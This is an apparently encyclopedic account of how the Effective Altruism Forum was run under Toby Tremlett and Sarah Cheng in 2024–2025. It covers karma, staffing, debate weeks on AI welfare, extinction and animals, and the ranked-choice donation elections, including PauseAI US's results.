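# The EA Forum under Toby Tremlett and Sarah Cheng, 2024 to 2025

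## The Forum, its team and their aims

The Effective Altruism Forum, or EA Forum, is a public website where people write about and discuss effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) owns the site and staffs it through its Online Team, which also produces the EA Newsletter and other web projects. According to its own *Effective Altruism Forum* page, the site opened in 2014 with material from an earlier group blog and relaunched in 2018 with new code and a dedicated team. Its subjects include global health, animal welfare, biosecurity and risks from AI.

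In 2024 and 2025 Toby Tremlett ran the Forum's content, and from autumn 2024 Sarah Cheng led its team. They organised polls and donation votes in which users recorded their opinions. They also influenced ordinary posting by approaching writers and promoting work they liked. Readers need to know how the site works and what the team wanted from it if they are to learn from this material how Forum users regarded AI.

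### How the site works

Longer or more developed writing appears on the Forum as a post. For exploratory thoughts, Tremlett's *Open thread 2026 Q2 April June* (2026) recommends a "quick take", a shorter contribution that the site shows separately. Readers vote posts, quick takes and comments up or down, and the votes add up to a score called karma, which authors accumulate too. According to the Forum's user manual, higher-rated posts are more visible on the front page, so early votes tend to bring in more readers and more votes.

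The weight of a vote on the EA Forum depends on the voter's karma. On the scale in the Forum's *Vote strength* page, a newcomer's vote is worth one point. A user with 1,000 karma can give two points with an ordinary vote or six with a "strong" one. A strong vote from someone with 10,000 karma is worth nine, and the maximum is 16. A post's score of 54 could therefore come from 54 newcomers or from six strong votes by users with 10,000 karma, so the score is a poor guide to how many people liked the post.

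In principle, karma doesn't measure agreement either, because comments have a separate agree/disagree vote. Cheng (2025) reported in *EA Forum update (June 2025)* that the team had also changed the text beside the karma buttons that year, from "How much do you like this overall?" to "Is this a valuable contribution?"

Most posts have several topic tags, such as "AI safety". Users can give a tag more or less weight in their own feed, or hide it. Each Wednesday the team emails a digest of the previous week's best posts. Tremlett (2026), in *New?*, recommends the digest to newcomers as the easiest way to get to know the site. Tremlett curates it, so it reflects an editor's judgement as well as users' votes.

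### The team

Tremlett joined the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in 2023 as Content Manager. In *Hello from the new Content Manager at CEA* he listed his likely duties as moderation, events, announcements and the digest or newsletter. He joined Lizka Vaintrob, who led the content team and had been its only member. Vaintrob announced her departure in October 2024, and by January 2025 Tremlett was the only person working on Forum content. His title became Content Strategist in the first half of 2025. Cheng said that his seniority had not changed and that they both wanted a title that made his role clearer to outsiders and reflected his autonomy. CEA's *Toby Tremlett* page describes him as running the newsletter and the non-engineering side of the Forum.

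Cheng, an engineer by background, joined the Online Team in late 2021 and spent most of her time there on features outside reading and writing, such as tools for local groups. Cheng (2025), in *What are we doing about the EA Forum?*, dates her start as interim Forum lead to late August 2024, but her June 2025 update gives October. Both dates fall after the Forum's debate week on AI welfare (the possible interests of AI systems for their own sake), which Tremlett ran on 1–7 July 2024. Tremlett had been asking users to help word the debate question since 30 May.

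By June 2025 Cheng had dropped "interim" from her title and was running the whole Online Team. She also took over as head moderator when JP Addison left CEA.

### Cheng's case for community building

When Cheng became interim lead, Forum usage had been falling since early 2023, and she thought the discussions produced too little intellectual progress. She asked whether the team should keep working on the Forum at all. In her answer, published in January 2025, she assumed that EA's future influence would be good for the world. She argued that for this influence to reach its potential, the movement had to grow and keep improving its ideas without abandoning its principles.

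Cheng thought a central online space was likely to serve both purposes well. Her main reason was that, to build common knowledge, a movement spread across many countries needs a place where members can see the same arguments and know that others have seen them. Local meetings cannot easily provide that. She also cited the 2022 EA Survey, in which 36% of highly engaged respondents said the online EA community was an important factor in their getting involved.

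Neither point is specific to the Forum. The survey figure covers the online community in general, and Cheng conceded that if the Forum, the EA subreddit and EA Twitter all started again with no users, she would not be confident in choosing the Forum. She favoured the Forum because it was already the nearest thing to a central space, and because improving an existing site is easier than building a new one.

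The Forum helps people find jobs and choose charities, but Cheng believed few users visit for those reasons. She thought they come for posts and comments by a core of committed writers, and that the other benefits depend on that core. She also thought a small number of very active users had an outsized influence on EA. In her view, a community's quality often declines unless somebody maintains it, and she guessed, with low confidence, that the team was already too small to do so. One full-time content worker could not follow every subject that mattered to EA.

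Cheng concluded that the team should think of itself "more as community builders than as a tech team". This meant spending more time with current and potential contributors and running more themed events and writing workshops. The team put off work on a mobile app, site speed, the wiki and personalised job recommendations. She was also considering more active moderation, prizes for good writing and a separate section for organisations' news.

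The plan treated AI as one topic among several. The team lacked the capacity to keep up expertise in AI safety, biosecurity, global health and the building of EA itself, so Cheng suggested that volunteers might help strengthen the "sub-communities" around these topics.

### What users said in reply

The most upvoted comment on Cheng's post came from the user titotal, who complained that the Forum was not much fun. Its tone imitated academic papers, attempts at levity often got downvoted, and titotal sometimes felt a pressure "to act like a robot". Cheng was unsure how far to go in addressing this. She replied that informality could cause misunderstandings and that newcomers judge EA by what they read on the Forum. Casual spaces already existed on Facebook, Slack and Discord. She expected the tone to relax by itself as users got to know one another, though she admitted that a relaxed tone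 might instead be what helps them do so.

Joanna Michalska wanted the Forum to stay serious, and her reply to titotal earned almost as much karma as his comment. She described two Discord servers and a Facebook group where casual posts had crowded out careful ones until the original members stopped contributing. Cheng agreed with her more than with titotal, and told another commenter that standards should, if anything, be somewhat higher.

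A user called geoffrey liked the Forum because amateurs could exchange rough ideas with experts there, and objected that "drive-by professional posts" spoiled this. In these posts, an organisation announces a job or promotes an idea, answers comments while the post is on the front page, and then disappears. Cheng agreed that overly professional posts discourage discussion, but they also lead to job applications and donations, and she did not think there were too many when she looked at the front page. She preferred to offset them with more posts by individuals.

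Brad West missed seeing new ideas for improving the world, and found that readers stuck to familiar subjects or to talking about the community itself. Cheng answered that ideas had to come from users, and that novelty was not necessarily the right goal. She also counted a good summary of existing research, or a practical way to carry out an old proposal, as progress, and said the easiest ideas might already have been taken.

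Ebenezer Dukakis blamed karma, arguing that users reward ten careful pages defending an obvious thesis over half a page introducing a revolutionary one. Jeff Kaufman, another long-standing user, thought it fair that writers should have to do some work to earn attention, and pointed to unusual proposals that had done well, including a long post about slowing down AI. Dukakis thought the same post supported his side, because nobody should have needed a 45-minute read by a senior member of the community before taking the idea seriously. Presentation and the author's standing may therefore affect karma too, which is a reason not to read a topic's karma as a direct measure of interest, though the exchange does not settle how the Forum treats new ideas in general.

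The most consequential disagreement was about whether the team could do much about the Forum's decline. A commenter called Jason suspected that the decline reflected the wider mood of the movement since FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major EA donor, collapsed in November 2022. Cheng said she had long believed this too. She changed her mind after talking to her colleague Will Howard, partly because she believed that traffic to 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation that links to the Forum, was still growing. She reasoned that if readers were still arriving, the Forum must be short of good content.

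Ryan Carey reasonably replied that the Forum serves people already committed to EA, so a loss of enthusiasm among them would show there first and at 80,000 Hours last. Will Aldred noted that applications to EA Global, CEA's conference series, fell by 42% between 2022 and 2024. Cheng replied that the events team had chosen to spend less when funding became scarcer. Cheng's evidence fits a weakening movement about as well as it fits a content problem. She called the new strategy a bet that might not work, and thought it would be "the easy way out" to assume that outside forces explained everything.

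### The themed events

Events were the most visible part of the strategy, although Tremlett had started running them well before Cheng wrote it down. These were the main ones in the two years:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Draft Amnesty Week |
| May 2024 | "Ways the world is getting better" banner |
| 1–7 July 2024 | AI Welfare Debate Week |
| 7–13 October 2024 | Animal Welfare vs Global Health Debate Week |
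| November–December 2024 | Giving Season, with a donation election |
| January 2025 | Good-news event |
| Late February 2025 | Draft Amnesty Week |
| 17–23 March 2025 | Existential Choices Debate Week |
| April 2025 | "DIY" debate week, with polls run by users |
| July 2025 | Careers week |
| 13–19 October 2025 | Draft Amnesty Week |
| November–December 2025 | Giving Season, with a donation election |

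Draft Amnesty Week invites people to publish unfinished or long-abandoned drafts under a label that excuses their roughness. It is the team's most direct response to users who find the Forum's standards intimidating. The early 2025 edition produced 52 posts, 14 of them with at least 50 karma. In *Announcing*, Tremlett (2025) scheduled a second edition for October to find out whether users had enough drafts for two a year.

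Users contributed to the good-news banner by placing an emoji on the front page with one sentence of good news and a link to a source. The site displayed the entries anonymously. Tremlett called the banner an experiment in *Toby Tremlett's Quick takes* (Tremlett, 2023), a thread he has added to ever since. One reader soon noticed that an entry on voting rights relied on a dataset that listed China as having universal suffrage.

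### Growth goals and a smaller team

Cheng had planned to spend most of 2025 on the Forum's community, but CEA prioritised growth in its strategy for 2025 and 2026, meaning more people reading about EA and starting work on its causes. The Online Team shifted its effort towards the newsletter, the main EA website and a board listing jobs and other opportunities.

The Forum's staffing fell during 2025. In January Cheng estimated it at about 3.5 full-time equivalents (FTE, the work of one full-time employee), with roughly one each for leadership, content and engineering and half of one for design. She expected the total to rise to 4. By June her estimate was 2.5, with content down to 0.75, and she worried that further cuts could lose most of the Forum's value. For 2026 she estimated a little over 1.5. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, Cheng (2026) describes the 2025 reduction as one from about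 5 FTE to about 2. The starting figure is higher than her January 2025 estimate and may date from before she took over.

CEA's priorities explain only part of the decline. Before the growth goals took effect, Cheng had been encouraging her staff to do whatever work they thought most useful, on the Forum or elsewhere, and this had already reduced the time they spent on the Forum.

The team met every growth target it set for 2025, and the newsletter passed 60,000 subscribers for the first time. Engagement with the Forum also stopped falling, despite the cuts. This seems at odds with Cheng's earlier guess that the team was too small to sustain the site, but her concern had been the quality of discussion, which engagement figures do not measure. She had also come to distrust those figures because she saw that drama drove engagement more than anything else and produced the worst comment sections.

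Cheng was proud of the results but uneasy about the goal of growth. She thought growth served the half of effective altruism that puts ideas into practice, and made sense as a priority if the other half, working out how to do the most good, was healthy. She was not convinced that it was. She wrote that CEA tried not to pursue its growth numbers at the expense of what they represented, but that her own experience had come closer to that than she liked. For example, she wanted the Forum to adopt a feature from LessWrong, a neighbouring discussion site, that lets moderators reject weak submissions. This would reduce the number of people posting, at least at first, and so count against a target for user growth. She preferred a smaller, healthier community and no longer trusted users to correct its faults by themselves.

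In 2026 the team stopped pursuing growth except on the opportunities board, and Cheng and Tremlett began planning a Forum more focused on ideas. On 27 July 2026 Cheng announced that she had left for an engineering job at 80,000 Hours. Rory Fenton became interim head of the Online Team, and Tremlett took over the Forum and its moderators. His profile now gives his title as EA Forum Product Lead. In a comment on Cheng's announcement, Tremlett wrote that he was more hopeful about the Forum than he had been for a long time, and credited her with winning support for it inside CEA.

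## Debate weeks on AI welfare and human survival

Debate weeks are the Forum's closest equivalent to an opinion survey about AI. For each one, Tremlett picked a statement, asked writers for posts about it and ran a front-page poll for seven days. Of the debates he ran in 2024 and 2025, AI mattered most in those on AI welfare and human survival.

### How the polls worked

The poll was a line across the top of the front page, running from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Users voted by dragging their avatar to a point on it. Tremlett (2024) set out the rules in *Announcing AI Welfare Debate Week (July 1-7)*. Users could move or withdraw their avatar as often as they liked during the week. Votes were public, but users saw other people's votes only if they clicked "view results", so they could make up their own minds first.

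Users who moved their avatar could also name the posts that had changed their mind. A post earned points according to how far the avatar moved, and the site ranked the "most influential" posts by points. The system didn't work well. In the first debate, only 30 users named a post, and Tremlett's announcement of the event ranked second.

The line held hundreds of avatars, so readers couldn't make out the overall distribution or the individual voters. In his review of the first event, Tremlett wanted the display redesigned and liked the idea of letting people attach a short statement to their vote. Voters could do this by October 2024, when a debate on animal welfare and global health drew 564 votes and 146 comments. In March 2025, the comments also appeared in a discussion thread, with a note of how each person had voted and whether they had since moved their vote.

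In April, Tremlett and Howard (2025) announced in *DIY debate week (April 28 - May 4th)* that all users could now put polls in their own posts. Jason asked for an option to hide voters' names. Will Howard refused because he expected people to choose it just because it was easiest. He explained that an early version of the slider had been anonymous, and that the team had made votes public so that people would take their own votes more seriously and be curious about how people they knew had voted. He saw the poll as a way to get individuals "to stake out their positions", not as a "tool for aggregating preferences".

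The votes were public, which is a good reason not to treat the results as a survey. People who vote under their own names may lean towards what colleagues or funders expect, and these votes did have an outside audience. After the AI welfare debate, an organisation connected with EA asked for the list of votes to inform its fundraising, and the team gave it the public data in a more readable form.

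### AI welfare, July 2024

The first debate's statement was "AI welfare should be an EA priority". Tremlett defined a priority as a cause that should receive 5% of EA's unrestricted talent and 5% of its unrestricted funding, meaning talent and money that people are free to allocate by comparing causes. He argued that if digital minds matter morally and are much easier to create than humans, they may make up most future minds, and that there may be little time to influence how people treat them. He still weakly disagreed with the statement at the start of the week. In *My current takes on AI welfare*, he wrote that he was unsure whether anyone could find out, even in principle, if a digital mind was conscious.

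A user called trammell argued for AI welfare as a cause in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2024). He worried less about machines suffering than about a future that is very comfortable for humans but contains few of the happy artificial minds it could have had. He also thought preventing that suffering was worth a lot of effort, and compared the problem with factory farming, which is hard to replace once people are used to eating meat. He had no view on how much money the cause should get.

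Ben Millwood preferred to wait on AI welfare, arguing that people will understand AI better later and can correct most mistakes about its welfare, whereas extinction is permanent. Nathan Young answered that training enough experts might take six years and that the public discussion could start sooner. Millwood saw no reason to think there would be only one such discussion.

Zach Stein-Perlman quantified the case for waiting. He estimated that if humanity survives and spreads through space, its computing power could support the equivalent of far more than 10^60 happy human lives. He estimated near-term AI suffering as equivalent to far less than 10^20 lives. On these figures, even a tiny reduction in the risk of losing that larger future outweighs everything that could be done for AI systems now, so ordinary AI safety work is also the best way to help digital minds. The argument assumes that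 how people treat AI in the coming decades won't determine how they treat it later, which Stein-Perlman himself identified as the questionable step. Derek Shiller, who wrote one of the week's posts, rejected this assumption. He thought digital minds might become so entangled in social life within a few decades that their position would be hard for later generations to change.

AI welfare and AI safety may also conflict more directly. *Digital Minds: Importance and Key Research Questions*, posted by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, has the highest score in the list on EA Forum's *AI Welfare Debate Week (2024)* (2024). That post and Lucius Caviola's *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact?* both raised the problem of "happy servants", which is whether it is acceptable to create AI systems that enjoy serving people. A system that wants what its makers want sounds better off than one that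 serves against its will, but Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, compared the idea to the story of a pig bred to want to be eaten. His guest Carl Shulman mentioned the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's thought experiment about an AI that loves its mission to fly into the sun and send back data. Schwitzgebel was torn, because a human astronaut who made the same sacrifice might seem heroic.

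On the last evening a user called JWS objected that nobody had justified a shift of 5%. EA funding came to about $981 million in 2023 by one estimate, so the proposal would cost about $49 million a year, nearly as much as the $54 million then going to animal welfare. JWS estimated that it would also require about 450 people, based on 5% of the 8,983 lifetime members of Giving What We Can, who pledge part of their income to charity. These resources would have to come from other causes. In JWS's view the week's posts had shown only that AI welfare could be important, and had not established that it probably was or what the money would achieve.

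Shiller agreed that the field couldn't absorb $50 million a year and that trying to spend it might do harm. But he thought that a potentially enormous problem that people might be able to do something about had a claim to priority before anyone could prove the case. He wished that some groups had campaigned against intensive animal farming in the 1930s, before it became established. Another commenter replied that this didn't answer the argument for leaving AI welfare until after AI safety, and was surprised that nobody had even roughly compared how much suffering each dollar would prevent if spent on AI welfare or on factory farming.

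JWS and Shiller held fairly similar positions in practice. JWS was happy to fund a few specialists, and Shiller thought a small core group might be enough. JWS's staffing figure was too high, because most people who pledge money don't work on EA causes. A commenter with survey data estimated that about 1,300 people worked in EA organisations, which would make 5% about 67 people. The $49 million figure is harder to dismiss, although another reader suggested starting with $5–10 million and adding more only as good opportunities appeared.

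The 5% threshold also makes the vote hard to interpret. The user Leo pointed out that somebody who wanted to give AI welfare 3% would have to disagree strongly, and would look like an opponent of the whole cause. The user finm noted that the statement gave no timescale. Jason asked how much of EA's money was unrestricted, because if only a tenth was, the proposal amounted to 0.5% of the total. Tremlett accepted several of these criticisms, but 340 people had already voted and he thought it unfair to change the question.

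Tremlett had hoped for 50 participants and got 558 voters. In his review he charted the final votes and called them "quite nicely distributed" along the scale, though he gave no average. He counted 53 users who moved at least a quarter of the scale, twice his target but fewer than one voter in ten. Most votes were first votes, and these came more towards the start of the week, before many of the posts had appeared. The poll therefore mostly recorded opinions people already held.

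Twenty-seven authors wrote the week's 28 posts. Seven posts had at least 50 karma at the time of the review, and Tremlett had personally approached all their authors except JWS. Users spent 127 hours on the debate posts during the week, or 11.6% of all engagement hours on the site. Total use did not clearly rise, and the daily average was higher the following week. The debate seems to have drawn attention away from other posts more than it brought in new readers. Tremlett decided to choose something "a bit less niche" next time.

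### Extinction or a better future, March 2025

The March 2025 debate was about longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future should be a major moral priority. Tremlett had noticed that people on the Forum used the word less and talked about preventing extinction instead. He worried that they would overlook other ways to improve the future, such as planning how to govern a world with very advanced AI. Users voted on whether an extra person or dollar would do more good by reducing "the chance of our extinction" or by increasing "the value of futures where we survive".

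"Our" meant all intelligent life originating on Earth, including AI. If conscious AI systems killed every human and went on to live good lives, this would not count as extinction. Tremlett included digital minds because they might account for much of the future's value.

The user Dan_Keys objected to this choice because preventing an AI takeover might be the best way both to avoid extinction and to improve the future, in which case the poll would be comparing the same work with itself. He thought such overlaps were common. A serious car crash, for example, can kill you or leave you with a much worse life, so avoiding one is valuable for both reasons. He suggested asking whether work against extinction was the work that most increased the future's value.

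Tremlett kept his wording, partly because people were already writing essays about it and partly because he didn't think the new version solved the problem. He advised people to agree if they wanted to prevent a takeover mainly to avoid extinction, and to disagree if they wanted to prevent it mainly for another benefit, such as keeping the future under democratic human control. As a result, two people who would fund the same work could end up at opposite ends of the line.

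Some voters did end up on opposite sides for this kind of reason. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote that the existential risk from AI deserved the most attention, but voted to disagree because he thought intelligent life would usually survive a takeover in the form of AI. Another user asked whether he had voted the wrong way by mistake. William Kiely thought the definition completely changed the ordinary meaning of the statement, so he ignored the definition and agreed fairly strongly. Others voted to disagree because they expected the future to contain more suffering than happiness, which has little to do with whether AI safety is a good use of money.

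On the first afternoon Tremlett hosted a two-hour written discussion, announced as the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025). MacAskill is a philosopher and a co-founder of CEA. The other guests were Mogensen, the grantmaker Tyler John, the independent researcher Michael St Jules and Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global pause in AI development. MacAskill warned that the word "extinction" would confuse people, because humans could die out while AI, or another species that evolved intelligence, carried on. Under the official definition, most AI safety work therefore counted as improving the future. He expected few people who understood the statement to agree with it, and thought it would be more interesting to compare four aims: having a future at all, making human-controlled futures better, making AI-controlled futures better, and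 making human control more likely.

Participants' estimates of the risk varied widely. The user finm put the chance of literal extinction this century well below 1%, because he could hardly imagine a catastrophe caused by AI that left no AI behind. Colbourn put it at about 90% unless governments stopped the development of superintelligence. MacAskill gave 1–5% for a slightly different event, a catastrophe this century after which intelligent life would never evolve on Earth again.

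Much of the gap between finm and Colbourn comes from what they counted as survival. Colbourn expected AI to wipe out the biosphere and thought the AI left behind would probably not matter morally, so he counted this as extinction. MacAskill thought it at least 80% likely that a takeover would leave many conscious AIs. During the discussion, Tremlett said a world containing only unconscious AI should count as extinction too. Cotton-Barratt objected that voters would then have to settle which minds have moral value before answering the question.

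John used a calculation to argue that even a high risk of extinction doesn't by itself make preventing extinction the better choice. Suppose that the risk is 90% and that the best possible future is 1,000 times as valuable as an ordinary one. If an ordinary future is worth 1, the expected value of the future is 0.1. Removing the risk raises it to 1. Leaving the risk in place but ensuring that any surviving future is the best possible one raises it to 100. John concluded that work against extinction would have to be ten times as tractable to be the better choice, though his figures imply about a hundred times. Colbourn called the 1,000 arbitrary and asked why preventing extinction now would mean permanently losing the better future. He also argued that the best future depended on aligning a superintelligence with human values, and that nobody had shown this to be possible.

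David Manheim had similar doubts. In the title of a post listed on EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), he asked whether increasing the value of futures was tractable. When he voted, he commented that there might be something meaningful to discuss if people had any workable way to influence future AI systems. Mogensen raised a related worry that extinction lasts forever, but an improvement in society's values may fade unless something locks it in. MacAskill thought such a lock-in, for example through institutions that AI enforces, was considerably more likely this century than extinction. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction was at least as likely.

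MacAskill found the history of AI safety the most persuasive argument for tractability. When there were almost no organisations to work for or donate to, he had doubted that anyone could do much about AI takeover. He now thought that years of research and institution-building had proved him wrong. This is a good argument for exploring ways to improve the future, but it doesn't identify one that works, which is what Manheim was asking for.

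Colbourn rightly thought that the votes meant little unless people also estimated extinction risk and said whether they thought AI successors would matter morally. Someone could disagree because they thought the risk was low, were pessimistic about the future, or didn't count AI takeover as extinction, so neither an average nor a majority would show how important voters thought AI was.

### A topic chosen by users, March 2026

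Tremlett liked user-run polls because they started conversations, and reported in *Using the EA Forum's Poll Feature* (August 2025) that asking people to explain their vote was "surprisingly effective" at producing comments. Users could later also choose the subject of a Forum-wide debate, as a reward for raising $15,000 for the previous Giving Season's donation fund. Tremlett invited suggestions in *Propose a debate topic* (January 2026).

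Tremlett recommended statements that would split the Forum and on which the average reader had no ready opinion. This makes sense if the aim is a lively discussion, but it also means that a divided result partly reflects how the organisers chose the question. Users suggested topics ranging from air pollution to cultivated meat, and several concerned AI. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the statement that EAs were giving too little weight to the possibility that transformative AI is still a long way off, and another user proposed "EA focuses too much on AI". Drawing on a comment by Kevin Xia, Tremlett entered the statement that if AI goes well for humans, it will by default go well for other sentient beings.

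That entry came third in the vote but became the topic because CEA vetoed the first two. Tremlett (2026), in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*, reminded users that CEA had reserved the right to do this for legal or practical reasons, though he had thought it unlikely. He said he couldn't share the reasons, and that one of the rejected debates might still take place later in the year. Andrew Roxby, a user, warned that unexplained vetoes of the community's first choices could damage trust. The vetoes also make the chosen topic weak evidence of what users most wanted to discuss.

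Tremlett asked users for help with the wording, then settled on "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals" for the debate of 23–29 March. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, but in his *AGI & Animals* (2026) thread, Tremlett deliberately left both "AGI" and "goes well" for voters to interpret. EdoArad, a user who had commented on the draft, preferred this looser approach because he cared more about hearing new ideas than about measuring the community's opinion.

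Peter Wildeford's answer depended on how he interpreted the question. He doubted that the work that makes AGI safe for humans would also protect animals, because an AI that learned today's human values might also learn today's indifference to animals. He was more hopeful about what would happen to animals in a future that had gone well for humans, because rapid growth and new technology would probably make factory farming obsolete. He voted near the middle. Several others were pessimistic because technological progress had so far been good for people but terrible for farmed animals. Tristan Katz argued that the answer should depend on wild animals, which far outnumber farmed animals, and a few people feared that humans would spread wild-animal suffering to other planets.

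When the debate closed, a user called Steven Rouk saw a slight majority on the "disagree" side of the published chart. He described one cluster of voters who mostly disagreed and another who slightly agreed, with few who mostly agreed. The middle of the scale was ambiguous. Jim Buhler voted "0% agree", the midpoint, because he thought nobody could predict the effect in either direction, but another participant wrote that this looked like the most pessimistic vote on the board. Tremlett had included the word "probably" in the announcement and defined it as 70%, so Michael Dickens, who had put the chance of a good outcome for animals at about 70%, wondered whether he should vote in the exact middle.

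## Votes on where money should go

In October 2024 Tremlett ran a debate about how to spend a specific hypothetical sum. In November and December of 2024 and 2025, he also let Forum users vote on how to divide real money among organisations, including AI organisations.

### $100 million for animals or for people

Users voted on whether it would be better to spend an extra $100 million on animal welfare than on global health. *Announcing Animal Welfare vs Global Health Debate Week (Oct 7-13)* (Tremlett, 2024) defined animal welfare as any work that primarily aims to make animals' lives better, and global health as any work that primarily aims to do the same for humans. Tremlett asked voters to imagine a trust that could spend the money over any period. For scale, he cited an estimate that farmed-animal advocacy in the US receives $91 million a year in donations.

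According to EA Forum data, the 564 votes averaged 0.70 on a scale from 0 (fully disagree) to 1 (fully agree), so voters leaned clearly towards animals.

Their main argument was cost-effectiveness. In Tremlett's discussion thread, Aaron Bergman cited an analysis by Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises EA funders. The think tank estimated that campaigns to get hens out of cages prevent more than ten times as much suffering per dollar as the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets. Bergman added that animal work receives far less money.

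Jeff Kaufman answered that such estimates depend on how much an animal's experience counts compared with a human's, and that a reasonable person could differ from Rethink Priorities by several orders of magnitude. For example, anyone who values one human above all the bees in a hive already differs from its figures by a factor of about a thousand. A user called CB asked how else people would arrive at these weights, and suspected that many choose a number that lets them carry on as before.

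Abraham Rowe, who founded the charity Wild Animal Initiative, doubted that animal organisations could use $100 million well. He thought they were already struggling to handle the roughly $200 million they received. He voted "strongly agree" only because the imaginary trust could wait several years, and would have strongly disagreed if it had to spend everything within two years.

After the debate, users argued about whether animal advocates had more reason to take part. The user weeatquince (2024) wrote in *weeatquince's Quick takes* that they did, because their organisations are short of money and a good result might bring some in. Michael St Jules added that the animal movement overlaps more with EA, and that one of its online communities directs members to the Forum. CB accepted that there was probably some bias, but had still expected global health, the older and more familiar cause,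 to get more votes. CB thought most people on the Forum really did prefer that this money go to animal welfare.

The 146 people who explained their vote averaged 0.72, which implies an average of just under 0.70 for the 418 who didn't. If animal advocates were keener to argue their case, that made almost no difference to the gap between the two groups. They may still have been keener to vote in the first place, which these averages don't measure.

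AI was not an option in the vote, but voters could take it into account. Tremlett told people who considered AI the most important cause that they could vote for indirect reasons, for example that people should be better off economically before AI transforms the world. Jason suggested a button for voters who had relied mainly on such reasons. Tremlett expected their reasons to vary too much for one button to be informative.

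### Giving Season

Giving Season is the Forum's programme of donation events at the end of each year. It includes Marginal Funding Week, when charities post about how they would use extra, or "marginal", funding. In 2024, for example, the Shrimp Welfare Project had its running costs covered until the end of 2026. It asked for money to buy electrical stunners at $55,000 each, which make the slaughter of at least 120 million shrimp a year less painful.

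Users then rank charities in the donation election to decide who receives a shared fund. To be eligible in 2024, an organization had to post during Marginal Funding Week and either be a registered charity in the UK or the US equivalent, or have one as its sponsor. Voters needed an account created before Giving Season was announced. They didn't have to donate, and donors got no extra votes.

CEA matched the first $5,000 of donations each year. In *Donation Election Fund Announcement*, Tremlett (2024) warned that early donations wouldn't necessarily increase what CEA gave, because the fund would probably reach the limit anyway. Late in the 2024 election, CEA offered another $5,000 in matching funds. Tremlett thought donations were more likely to affect CEA's contribution this time, and on the EA Forum's *Donation Election* page he estimated a 20% chance that donors would use the full match.

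Anyone who gave more than $50 could request a deliberately bad drawing of an animal. Larger donation totals earned rewards for everyone, such as another good-news banner at $15,000.

The election paid out about $25,600. Organisations raised more by posting on the Forum during the 2024 season, between $130,000 and $150,000 by the team's estimate in *Giving season 2025 announcement* (2025).

### How the count worked in 2024

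*Donation Election* (Tremlett and Howard, 2024) describes a ranked-choice vote in which voters list as many charities as they like in order of preference. The site counts each ballot for the charity at the top, then eliminates the charity with the fewest ballots and moves those ballots to the next remaining charity on each voter's list. It repeats this until three charities remain, and divides the fund among them in proportion to their final counts. A ballot that lists none of the three has no effect on the split.

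In 2024 there were 485 voters and 39 candidates. Tremlett (2024), in *2024 Donation Election Results*, published these figures for the winners and the top three runners-up:

| Charity | Ballots ranking it anywhere | First choices | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 249 | 32 | $9,484 |
| EA Animal Welfare Fund | 251 | 60 | $8,271 |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | 260 | 36 | $7,844 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 187 | 44 | none |
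| PauseAI US | 166 | 43 | none |
| Wild Animal Initiative | 192 | 24 | none |

Fewer voters ranked Rethink Priorities first than AMF or PauseAI US, but it received the most money. Tremlett reported that 359 ballots counted towards the three winners, and the payouts correspond to final counts of 133, 116 and 110. About 100 of Rethink Priorities' 133 votes therefore came from people whose first choice was another charity.

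The last elimination shows how this happened. When AMF dropped out, 27 of its votes went to Rethink Priorities, 11 to the Animal Welfare Fund and 10 to the Shrimp Welfare Project. Going by the final counts, this increased Rethink Priorities' lead over the Animal Welfare Fund from one vote to 17.

A few days before the end, Jason had pointed out this advantage in *Donation Election Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2024), noting that Rethink Priorities works on several causes and so is an acceptable second choice for people whose favourite cause has lost its last candidate. He thought the top five, which still included AMF and PauseAI US, represented the voters better than the top three did. The order of the winners also depended on where the count stopped. If it had continued until one charity was left, the Animal Welfare Fund would have won.

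The remaining 126 voters, about a quarter, had ranked none of the winners. This surprised the user OscarD, because these voters could have added a leading charity at the bottom of their list without hurting their favourites' chances. OscarD guessed that many had voted early and never returned. The front page showed the running totals once 100 people had voted, and the rules allowed people to change their rankings tactically in response. The organisers kept the exact closing time secret to discourage last-minute switching.

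### PauseAI US and the other AI candidates

In *Meet the candidates in the Forum’s Donation Election (2024)*, Tremlett (2024) listed six organisations under AI safety. MATS Research trains people to work in the field, while Apart Research and PIBBSS support research. The Midas Project campaigns for AI companies to behave responsibly. Whylome is a small scientific research group. PauseAI US campaigns for an indefinite global halt to the development of the most advanced AI, until people can be confident that it is safe.

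PauseAI US did best of the six. Nearly 9% of voters put it first, a larger share than for Rethink Priorities or the Shrimp Welfare Project. MATS was among the runners-up on 29 November, behind PauseAI US and Wild Animal Initiative, but neither it nor the other four reached the top six in the final results.

Two supporters of PauseAI US said it was short of money or that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of EA causes, had neglected it. Kenneth_Diao wanted more public pressure to slow AI down, though he was agnostic about a complete pause. He left out the other AI organisations because he doubted that they wanted to slow it enough. Jackson Wagner placed PauseAI US high partly for tactical reasons, because he saw it as one of the candidates focused on the long-term future that could win.

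Sarah Cheng also made it her first choice. She was generally sceptical of pausing AI but found the group's Marginal Funding Week post "surprisingly convincing", and had some sympathy for the view that the Forum's money should go to charities that struggle to raise it elsewhere. She spent little time on the decision because her vote wasn't affecting the result at that point.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, appealed to voters in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*. She wrote that the group had a good chance of winning and that the Animal Welfare Fund seemed to be its main competitor. The next day, another user asked for criticisms of PauseAI in a thread that received 71 comments, according to the EA Forum's *Donation Election* page.

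OscarD found in the published ballots that 10 of the 44 people who ranked every charity put PauseAI US last. A group therapy charity and one working on drug-resistant infections came next, with five last-place rankings each. OscarD thought most of the pattern was noise, but that a surprisingly large minority might consider PauseAI US harmful. Jason wasn't surprised, because comments on its work ranged from "pivotal" to "net negative".

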